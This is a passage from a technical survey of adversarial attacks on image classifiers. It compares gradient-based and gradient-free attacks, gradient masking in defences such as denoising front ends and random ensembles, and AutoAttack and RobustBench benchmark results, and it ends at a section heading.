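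Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training looks more promising. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with both kept 32.41% accuracy after all four attacks, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. The advantage shrank to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Zou and colleagues did not design an adaptive attack for either network.

### A front end that hides the gradient

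Boytsov and colleagues produced much stronger gradient masking with a defence made entirely of ordinary parts. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the denoiser on PGD examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate. The denoiser has no rounding step and makes no random choices. It also has a shortcut that carries the picture past its layers, which normally helps gradients flow.

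The combination was tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and on 200 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
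| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 62% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD barely affected models that had almost no robustness, even though it used 50 steps and five random starts, which would count as a reasonable test in many papers. FAB also failed against these models.

Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients on a larger ResNet and found no infinite or undefined values and only 10–30% close to zero, so the gradients were not missing. Finite-difference PGD, which estimates the gradient from score differences, worked far better on CIFAR-10. The slope of the loss over a short distance evidently provided useful information there that the derivative at a single point did not. This supports Uesato and colleagues' view that the two kinds of information differ qualitatively.

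BPDA was the most effective attack because the front end changes each picture very little. It broke every ImageNet picture in the sample for both classifiers, while Square Attack left the vision transformer with 21% accuracy. So in these tests, Square Attack broke no picture that a well-designed gradient-based attack could not.

Square Attack was still useful as a warning, but accuracy under it may greatly overestimate robustness. Boytsov and colleagues added the front end to a classifier already adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. APGD and FAB left 92.4% accuracy, and adding Square Attack lowered this to 41.0%. A transfer attack from the same classifier without the front end left only 15.2%.

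In a further check, finite differences showed no general advantage. On three adversarially trained networks without a front end, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 42–53%, compared with 53–65% for finite-difference PGD. Finite-difference PGD was stronger only when the front end was present.

Another warning sign was that some models with front ends kept part of their accuracy even at a budget of 1, which allows any image at all. An evaluator can check for this using PGD alone.

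### Random features and a rippling loss

The cause of the masking is easier to see in a case from *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine scores a picture by measuring its similarity to every training picture and adding up the results with learned weights. This is slow with a large training set, so a random-feature classifier approximates the similarities with thousands of random waves. SPSA beats PGD on only one kind of model in the paper, the random-feature classifier that approximates the Laplacian kernel.

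On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, the approximation looks almost as robust as the exact machine under PGD. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and the same training loss, PGD leaves 85.08% accuracy on the exact machine and 84.62% on the approximation with 50,000 random features. SPSA leaves 88.00% on the exact machine but only 30.12% on the approximation, a gap of more than 50 points that testing with PGD alone would not have shown.

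*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* attributes the masking to the frequencies of the waves. For the Laplacian kernel, they come from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces extremely high values. A wave with a very high frequency can dominate the derivative while hardly affecting the score. For example, consider

$$f(x)=x+0.0005\,\sin(10{,}000\,x).$$

The ripple never changes $f$ by more than 0.0005, so $f$ rises almost exactly in line with $x$. But its derivative is $1+5\cos(10{,}000\,x)$, which swings between −4 and 6 and is negative at about 44% of points, so PGD would move the wrong way almost half the time. With the step of 0.001 that the study used at this budget, SPSA's estimate of the slope always lies between about 0.7 and 1.3, so it always has the right sign.

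A gradient-based attack could also smooth the ripple by averaging the backpropagated gradients at many random points near $x$. This average estimates the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, which is the same idea as EOT. The study compares SPSA with PGD and APGD, but not with an attack that uses such an average. The result therefore shows that PGD overestimated the model's robustness, but not whether a gradient-based attack with averaging would match SPSA.

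### Noise and altered scores against query attacks

Other defences instead mislead gradient-free attacks and leave the gradient intact. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise to every picture a service receives. They find that the protection depends on how large this noise is relative to the changes the attacker makes to probe the model.

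A linear model shows where this ratio comes from. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the vector of weights has length $w$. An NES attacker takes a step of σ each way along a Gaussian direction, and the defender adds noise with standard deviation ν to every value in both queries. The useful part of the score difference has a typical size of $2\sigma w$, and the random part has a typical size of $\sqrt{2}\,\nu w$. Their ratio is

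$$\frac{\text{random part}}{\text{useful part}}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu w}{2\sigma w}=\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

The steepness of the score cancels, so the ratio of the random part to the useful part depends only on ν and σ. With the NES step of 0.001 and noise of 0.01, this ratio is about seven.

An attacker who knows about the noise can send each query 50 times and average the scores. This makes the two parts about equal, but it would raise the median number of queries for the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues from 11,550 to almost 580,000. The attacker can instead increase σ to 0.01, which lowers the ratio to 0.7 without extra queries. The defender can respond by adding more noise, but too much makes the classifier misclassify ordinary pictures. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on noisy pictures so that it tolerates more noise before this happens.

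Noise can also disrupt attacks that use only labels. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that these attacks work close to the decision boundary, where a slight random shift can change the label. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise at right angles to it matters, and that part has standard deviation ν. With ν = 0.01, the noise changes the label of a picture at an L2 distance of 0.005 from the boundary in about 31% of queries. At 0.13, the median distance HopSkipJump found on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the label almost never changes. The noise can therefore confuse HopSkipJump's binary search while only slightly reducing the service's accuracy.

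The defender's noise does not hinder an attacker who has the weights. In the linear model, the gradient equals the weights whatever noise the defender adds. In a deep network, the gradient varies somewhat with the noise, but the attacker can switch the noise off or average over it with EOT. An evaluator who compared the two classes on such a model would find PGD far stronger than NES. Because PGD is normally stronger, the evaluator would see no sign that the defence had caused the gradient-free attack to fail.

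*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) adjusts the network's output logits instead of the input image, so that within short intervals the reported margin rises when the true margin falls. Square Attack then rejects changes that lower the true margin and keeps changes that raise it. The defence does not change the predicted labels, so every adversarial example for the undefended network still works.

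### Random ensembles

Boytsov and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler defence. They trained three networks and chose one at random each time the attacker asked for a prediction or a gradient. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the same budget as before.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | not run |
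| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

PGD shows that the plain ensemble has almost no robustness, but its accuracy under Square Attack is still 76%. Suppose the three networks give the same picture margins of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. Once Square Attack has drawn the third network, it accepts a change only if the new margin it measures is below 0.05. A change that lowers all three margins by 0.04 would help the attack, but it is accepted only if the attack draws the third network again. If the attack draws the first network at the start, the margin only has to be below 0.30. The attack may then accept a change that raises every margin by 0.04, because the margins of the second and third networks would still be below 0.30.

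PGD works without averaging because the three networks share an architecture, which lets it find changes that fool all of them. Boytsov and colleagues tested this explanation with an ensemble of three different architectures, each with light adversarial training. PGD reduced the individual networks to 30% accuracy on average, but the ensemble only to 64%. AutoAttack with EOT reduced the ensemble to 29%. Randomness can therefore also defeat an ordinary gradient-based attack, though here averaging the gradients was enough to make the attack work again.

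On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced the plain ResNet-18 ensemble to 2% accuracy, the same as a single network. This may be because the three members were nearly identical copies of one pre-trained network, in which case choosing among them at random would change nothing.

Combining the front end with the ensemble defeats ordinary attacks of both classes, as the last row of the table shows. In the most extreme case, the classifiers were also adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. A version of AutoAttack with EOT and Square Attack left accuracy at 90.8%, above the 71.1% of the best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that excludes randomised models. But a transfer attack from the classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%. An evaluator who relied on the agreement between the two classes of attack would have overestimated the model's robustness by more than 70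 points.

### A model that passes the Square Attack test

Many papers now use Square Attack to check for gradient masking. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier built from artificial oscillators, units that repeatedly pull one another towards a shared rhythm. The oscillators start in random states, so the same picture can produce slightly different scores each time. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another.

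The model had no adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was 86.81%. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five starts | 76.10% |
| Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues note that Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack here, as expected if the gradients are informative. But this comparison is weak evidence of informative gradients when the model is randomised. Square Attack was also much weaker than PGD on the plain ensemble of ResNet-18s, where it failed because the network was chosen at random. Random starting states could hamper it in the same way. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models contains only gradient-based attacks, so it cannot compensate for Square Attack's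 weakness.

The transfer attack is more informative because it lowered accuracy six points further than AutoAttack did, without using gradients or scores from the target. AutoAttack and PGD must therefore have missed adversarial examples for some images. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

Combining the results image by image could lower the bound on robust accuracy without any new attack. PGD broke about 10.7% of the test images, and the transfer attack broke about 16.2%. If the transfer attack also broke every image that PGD broke, the combined robust accuracy would be 70.59%. If the two attacks broke no images in common, it would be about 59.9%.

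The transfer results also weaken the case for one part of the method, learning to predict altered views. Under AutoAttack, it raised the oscillator network's robust accuracy from 64.98% to 76.63%, a gain of 11.65 points. Under the transfer attack, the gain was only 3.54 points, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Taking the lower result for each network (64.98% and 70.59%) gives a gain of 5.61 points, so around half of the apparent improvement may come from making AutoAttack less effective.

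A substitute more similar to the robust model might succeed more often than ResNet-50. Habibi and colleagues trained a version of the model whose oscillators have four dimensions instead of two, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.03%. This version shares most of its design with the robust one, and its gradients clearly lead to adversarial examples. An adaptive attack could use it as the substitute, or start PGD on the robust version from adversarial examples found on it.

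### A separate weakness or a badly run attack

These cases mostly support the view that a gap between the classes comes from a badly run gradient-based attack. The clearest evidence is BPDA's complete success against the front end, which a gradient-free attack could not have improved on. On the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, changing the norm of the PGD attack was enough to find most of the adversarial examples it had missed. The random-feature classifier is the only case here in which a gradient-free attack has a large lead that no gradient-based attack has closed. There is good reason to think that averaging gradients would close it, because the classifier's loss is smooth but rippling.

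However, calling an attack badly run can be unfair to the evaluator. PGD with 50 steps and five starts is not careless, and the front end gave no obvious reason to distrust the result. BPDA worked because Boytsov and colleagues knew that the front end barely changes the image.

Adaptive attacks, including gradient-free ones, depend on understanding how a defence processes an image. Against random noise, the attacker can take larger steps or repeat queries. Against a random ensemble, an evaluator with access to all three networks can run Square Attack on their average score, which removes the randomness that disrupted the attack. If Square Attack fails on a randomised model without such changes, its failure is poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random choices first, and this applies here too.

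This evidence also has a selection effect. Researchers are more likely to publish a case once they can explain it, and an explanation often leads directly to a repaired gradient-based attack. Cases in which a gradient-free attack succeeds for no apparent reason may therefore be harder to find in the literature. Most of the comparisons report only the overall accuracy under each attack. That is enough when an attack succeeds on every picture. When a model has some real robustness, however, the two classes of attack may succeed on different pictures, which overall accuracy does not show.

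The AutoAttack results of Zou and colleagues are weak evidence of such a difference. If the figures are running totals, Square Attack fooled each of the twelve networks on a further 0.4% to 3.0% of the test images after the package's standard gradient-based attacks, APGD and FAB, had finished. Some of these networks had only ordinary training, so a defence that hides gradients cannot explain all of the extra successes. APGD might have found the same failures with more random starts.

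## Evidence from benchmarks of image classifiers

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks in the paper that introduced AutoAttack. For each network, they list its accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks and under all four combined. Readers can use these figures to work out how often a gradient-free attack succeeded on images where gradient-based attacks had failed, for models with and without masked gradients.

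### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, with settings that the user does not have to tune:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, in one run of up to 5,000 queries.

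The nine classes are the wrong ones with the highest scores on the original picture. For a target class $t$, the DLR loss becomes

$$\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{\text{1st}}-(z_{\text{3rd}}+z_{\text{4th}})/2},$$

which still does not change if someone rescales the logits. Aiming at particular classes made a large difference on some networks. One CIFAR-10 network kept 48.41% accuracy under APGD with the ordinary DLR loss and five random starts, but only 35.93% under the targeted version.

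Square Attack is the only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack that does not backpropagate through the model. Croce and Hein included it for diversity, because one kind of attack can fail completely on some classifiers and because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

The standard version of the package passes only unbroken images from one attack to the next. This doesn't change the final accuracy, apart from random variation, but it means each intermediate figure reflects all the attacks run so far. These figures can be misleading. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. Square Attack alone breaks 3,404 of these, leaving 53.10% accuracy. If it runs last, at most 4,428 images remain, and it breaks at most 24 of them. Its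 column would then show 44.04%, the lowest of the four, although it is the weakest attack on this network. If it ran first, it would account for all 3,404 images, and the gradient-based attacks for the remaining 906.

Croce and Hein avoided this problem in their tables by running every attack on the whole test set, or on 1,000 images for ImageNet.

### What Square Attack adds on CIFAR-10

*Less is More*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, says that the individual contributions of AutoAttack's parts have not been explored enough. The 2020 tables do give an upper limit on Square Attack's contribution. They do not list accuracy under the three gradient-based attacks combined, but it cannot be higher than the lowest accuracy under any one of them. Subtracting the accuracy under all four attacks from that lowest figure gives the most that Square Attack can have further reduced accuracy.

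The table shows this for eight CIFAR-10 networks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The first five are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and the last three have masked gradients.

| Training method or defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Most that Square adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 0.01 |
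| Early stopping | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% | 0.01 |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 0.02 |
| PGD training (2017) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 0.24 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% | 0.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 2.17 |
| Pang and colleagues' loss (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
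| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 13.84 |

Square Attack adds almost nothing on the ordinary networks. Across all 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the median upper limit on its contribution is 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000. The limit exceeds 0.3 points for only six networks. In five of those six, switching APGD from cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, which suggests that their gradients are partly masked. Even in these networks, some of the extra successes may come from a gradient-based attack, because APGD and FAB can also break different images from each other.

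Results differ widely across the three masked networks. Against Pang and colleagues' network, Square Attack beats cross-entropy APGD by almost 54 points but adds nothing to APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which succeeds on every image. Against k-winners-take-all, whose output jumps as the input changes, Square Attack does better than all three gradient-based attacks. Running it with ten starts of 10,000 queries each lowered accuracy further, to 8.0% on 500 images.

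Square Attack can also fail on a model whose gradients are useful to an attacker. Croce and Hein tested an ensemble trained to make its members' predictions diverse, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. Cross-entropy APGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 93.44% to 0.18%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 88.55%. Square Attack therefore overestimated robustness by as much as cross-entropy APGD does in its worst cases, so neither attack can safely replace the other.

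For randomised defences, the researchers changed Square Attack to accept a step only if the loss improved on average over 20 forward passes. It was still far weaker than APGD with averaged gradients. On one randomised ensemble, Square Attack reduced accuracy from 82.39% on unaltered images to 78.61%, while cross-entropy APGD reduced it to 48.81%. The computation needed for the extra passes limited Square Attack to 1,000 iterations, which may explain part of this gap.

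### MNIST, where random search came out ahead

The results on MNIST are almost the reverse of those on CIFAR-10. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Square Attack reduced accuracy further than any of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks on eight of nine networks, and the ninth had no robustness. In the most extreme of the eight cases, accuracy was 93.56% under the best gradient-based attack, 88.00% under Square Attack and 87.99% under all four attacks combined. The gradient-based attacks therefore broke only one image in 10,000 that Square Attack had missed.

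One of these networks comes with certificates proving that its true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. The best gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 93.97%, almost as low as the 93.96% reached by all four attacks together. Square Attack therefore narrowed the range in which the true value must lie from 1.56 percentage points to about 0.65.

Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found similar results with a larger budget of 50 runs per image, each with up to 20,000 queries. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with TRADES to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the previous best published attack, which was gradient-based. On the MNIST network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best published gradient-based attack. Researchers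 had attacked both networks for years without limits on computation, so these are harder tests than a comparison with one run of PGD.

They also attacked two defences that penalise large or dissimilar logits during training. Earlier work had broken both, but needed up to 10,000 random starts of PGD per image. The table shows robust accuracy. Many-start PGD used 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack used one run of at most 20,000 queries.

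| Defence and dataset | PGD, one start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On the MNIST networks, PGD with one start overestimates robustness by more than 58 points. Extra starts remove nearly all of that error, so the gradients lead to adversarial examples from some starting points. SignHunter, a gradient-free attack that searches for the gradient's signs, has almost the same weakness as PGD with one start. In this case, Square Attack is more similar to PGD with many starts than to SignHunter.

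### Solving for the closest example in a linear region

PGD can also miss adversarial examples for a model that has no unusual defence. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, use the fact that many networks are piecewise linear. Within one linear region, finding the smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum for that region. Solving this problem in every region would give the true smallest change, but a network has far too many regions for that.

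The attack therefore samples regions near the best adversarial example found so far:

1. For each of several wrong classes, take the nearest training image that the model puts in that class. Halve the line from it to the original repeatedly until the decision boundary is close.
2. Choose a random point near the current best example, with a bias towards the original picture, and find the linear region that contains it.
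3. Solve for the smallest successful change within that region, and keep it if it is smaller than the best so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 400 or 500 regions per starting image.

A one-pixel example shows the advantage. Suppose the margin is 0.15 at the original picture, rises to 0.16 when the pixel brightens by 0.05, then falls linearly to −0.05 at 0.2. Because the margin first rises with brightness, PGD darkens the pixel and moves away from the boundary. If the linear-region attack samples any point between 0.05 and 0.2, it can use the formula for that whole piece to find the boundary at 0.05 + 0.16/1.4, or about 0.164.

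Croce and colleagues call the attack gradient-free because it does not use gradient steps to increase the loss. However, it needs the weights and uses backpropagation to compute the limits of each region, so it is gradient-based under the definition used here, although it behaves quite differently from PGD. Its successes show a weakness of local gradient ascent and do not depend on avoiding derivatives.

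The largest gains came from L2 attacks on the MNIST network trained with L-infinity PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues appear to have attacked the same network, so the table combines the two studies. The test images may differ, but the studies' results for PGD with one start are close enough for a rough comparison.

| Attack | Study | L2 budget 2.0 | L2 budget 2.5 | L2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
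| PGD, one start | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, one start | Croce and colleagues | 81.2% | 75.8% | 65.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | Croce and colleagues | 53.6% | 24.8% | 6.4% |
| Carlini & Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Croce and colleagues | 64.4% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| SignHunter | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
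| Bandits | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Linear-region attack | Croce and colleagues | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2.0, the network looks moderately robust under PGD with 10,000 starts, but the linear-region attack breaks it almost completely. The four gradient-free attacks differ by up to 79 points, and three of them are weaker than PGD with a single start. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking. SignHunter fails because its L2 version tries only changes that alter every pixel value by the same amount.

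On other models, the linear-region attack's advantage was much smaller. Croce and colleagues compared the accuracy under each attack with the lowest accuracy that any attack reached, and averaged the difference over three networks and five budgets per dataset. On MNIST, the average difference was 0.5 percentage points for the linear-region attack, 10.1 for PGD with 10,000 starts and 16.8 for Carlini & Wagner. On CIFAR-10, Carlini & Wagner did slightly better than the linear-region attack, with an average difference of 0.4 points against 0.6, while PGD's was 5.2. On two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with nearly 2.9 million units each, PGD with 1,000 starts was never more than three points behind, though that test covered only 100 images.

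The new attack also came within 5 points of the best result on each of these networks, while PGD with 10,000 starts fell as much as 50.4 points short. But the new attack was slower, taking about 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, compared with 55 for Carlini & Wagner and 18 for PGD at a single budget.

### Black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models

An outsider cannot use the linear-region attack or PGD on a model whose weights are private. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measures what outsiders can achieve by testing 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The first test compared an undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The second added another transfer attack and covered nine robust models, from a simple ResNet-18 to large networks with extensive pre-training. The attacks were untargeted, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

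The table lists attack success rates, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. Swin-L was the most robust ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time of the tests.

| Attack | Kind | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | transfer | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | hybrid | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | hybrid | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
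| SignFlip | query, labels only | 40% or less | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square Attack | query, scores | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | white-box | not tested | 43.84% | 25.98% |

LGV was the strongest of the ten transfer attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but succeeded on fewer than 3% of images. The two hybrid attacks, which combine substitute models with queries, did little better. Quadrupling their query budgets still left their success rates far below those on the undefended network. Square Attack was clearly the strongest black-box attack, but reached only about a third of AutoAttack's success rate on both robust models.

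The results for transfer attacks depend heavily on the substitute model. Djilani and colleagues first computed these attacks on substitutes with ordinary training, which rely on different features from a robust target. When they switched to robust substitutes, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, above Square Attack's 8.65%. The new substitutes for BASES included Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design from the same research group, so an attacker without a substitute this similar to the target might succeed less often. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes made the attacks less effective. The success rate of GHOST, another transfer attack, fell from 49.36% to 17.95%.

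Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against black-box attacks, and the results for most of their models support this. The exception is an ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranked second on the ImageNet leaderboard under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks succeeded on it more often than on simple adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is responsible, because it resembles the substitute models that the attackers use.

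### How the choice of attack changes a ranking

That ensemble's rank changed with the kind of attack. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues found that rank can also change with the settings of a single attack. They tested 15 attacks on 16 models and plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and the number of steps or queries. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, the TRADES network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one at a budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. They therefore recommend comparing models across whole curves rather than at a single budget.

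Their results at 8/255 also show that the models' ranking changes between attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 models. ADP is an ensemble trained for diverse predictions, and RSE adds random noise inside the network. NATTACK is a gradient-free attack that learns a distribution of image changes, such that a random sample from it is likely to fool the model. All three gradient-free attacks could use up to 20,000 queries per image.

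| Attack | Class | PGD training | TRADES | ADP | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient-based | 56.0% | 60.9% | 56.0% | 29.0% |
| BIM | gradient-based | 48.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| NES | gradient-free | 65.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
| SPSA | gradient-free | 61.1% | 64.9% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK | gradient-free | 48.6% | 55.8% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

ADP appears as robust as PGD training under FGSM, but BIM, which takes many steps, shows that ADP is far weaker. The ranking changes even though both attacks are gradient-based. RSE ranks first in robustness among the four models under NES, because its random noise disrupts gradient estimation, but third under BIM. Dong and colleagues averaged the gradients in their white-box attacks on randomised models, so the noise protected RSE less against BIM.

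The two adversarially trained networks keep the same order in every row. On the PGD-trained network, the best gradient-based and gradient-free attacks differ by only 0.3 points, while NES and NATTACK, both gradient-free, differ by 16.9. Comparing BIM with NES would therefore suggest that gradient-based attacks are much stronger, while comparing it with NATTACK would show almost no difference.

NATTACK beats BIM by one point on the TRADES network, but it does worse than a stronger gradient-based attack. AutoAttack's targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 53.10% on what appears to be the same network, compared with 55.8% for NATTACK.

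### How unequal budgets affect the comparison

These benchmarks give gradient-based and gradient-free attacks different amounts of computation, and it is not obvious how to define an equal amount. AutoAttack's two versions of APGD take 1,000 steps per image in total, each with one forward and one backward pass. Square Attack takes up to 5,000 forward passes. Square Attack can therefore use more passes, but each one returns only a list of scores, while each backward pass in APGD returns 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image.

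The effect of extra queries varies widely between models. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries and to 88.25% with up to a million. On k-winners-take-all, raising the limit from 5,000 to 100,000 queries reduced accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0%, although the second figure comes from a smaller sample. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a search has finished just because it used a standard number of queries.

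Square Attack left the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 53.10% accuracy, about nine points more than AutoAttack did. NATTACK left 48.6% on what is probably the same network, which would close about half of that gap. However, NATTACK had four times as many queries as Square Attack, so the two benchmarks cannot show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the extra queries.

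The image-by-image results from AutoAttack are less sensitive to this problem, at least in one direction. When the gradients are informative, the gradient-based attacks succeed on nearly every image that Square Attack can break with 5,000 queries. A longer random search might still break images that APGD and FAB miss. Agreement between the two classes of attack cannot rule this out, and certificates tight enough to do so, like the one for the MNIST network, are rare.

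### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for new defences. The 2026 papers on reinforcement learning and artificial oscillators discussed earlier both used it. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack for its rankings. The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy for each model, which can be lower than the AutoAttack result if another attack has done better, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. The leaderboard held more than 120 models when that paper was written.

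Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Since September 2021, the package has automatically checked for models on which the standard version may be unsuitable, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Boytsov and colleagues consider its warning about randomised models easy to miss. They had used AutoAttack on a randomised defence without realising that the attack could fail.

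More recent criticism concerns the use of a fixed set of attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews evidence that newer attacks can change leaderboard rankings. For example, Margin Decomposition reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, so a network's training method alone does not guarantee that its gradients are informative.

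*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* proposes an attack that uses gradients more efficiently than AutoAttack. It learns which starting directions work against a particular model and stops early on images that seem too hard to break. On nearly 50 defended models, it reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth as many steps on average. Margin Decomposition is also gradient-based. AutoAttack's remaining errors on these models therefore came at least partly from how it used gradients, and they could be found without adding more gradient-free attacks.

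## Evidence from ranking thousands of architectures

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the attack, but their benchmark covered only 16 models. Researchers have since run gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on 6,466 small networks, which allows a much larger comparison of rankings.

### Measuring agreement about order

The invented accuracies below show why the level and the order need separate measures.

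| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| B | 49% | 47% | 60% |
| C | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 47% | 49% | 20% |

Attacks 1 and 2 leave the same average accuracy, 48.5%, and each model's accuracy differs by only 2 points between them. But model A ranks first under attack 1 and third under attack 2, where model C ranks first. Attack 3 leaves very different accuracies, but the models rank in the same order as under attack 1.

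Kendall's rank correlation, τ, looks at every pair of models. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that two attacks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. Attacks 1 and 2 agree on A and B and on C and D, but disagree on the other four pairs, so τ is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each of the $n$ models:

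$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Every model moves by two places, so $r_s$ is 1 − 96/60, or −0.6. Both measures equal 1 for attacks 1 and 3. Since the two measures give different values for the same rankings, a Kendall value from one study cannot be compared directly with a Spearman value from another.

### Ordinary training: 6,466 networks and four attacks

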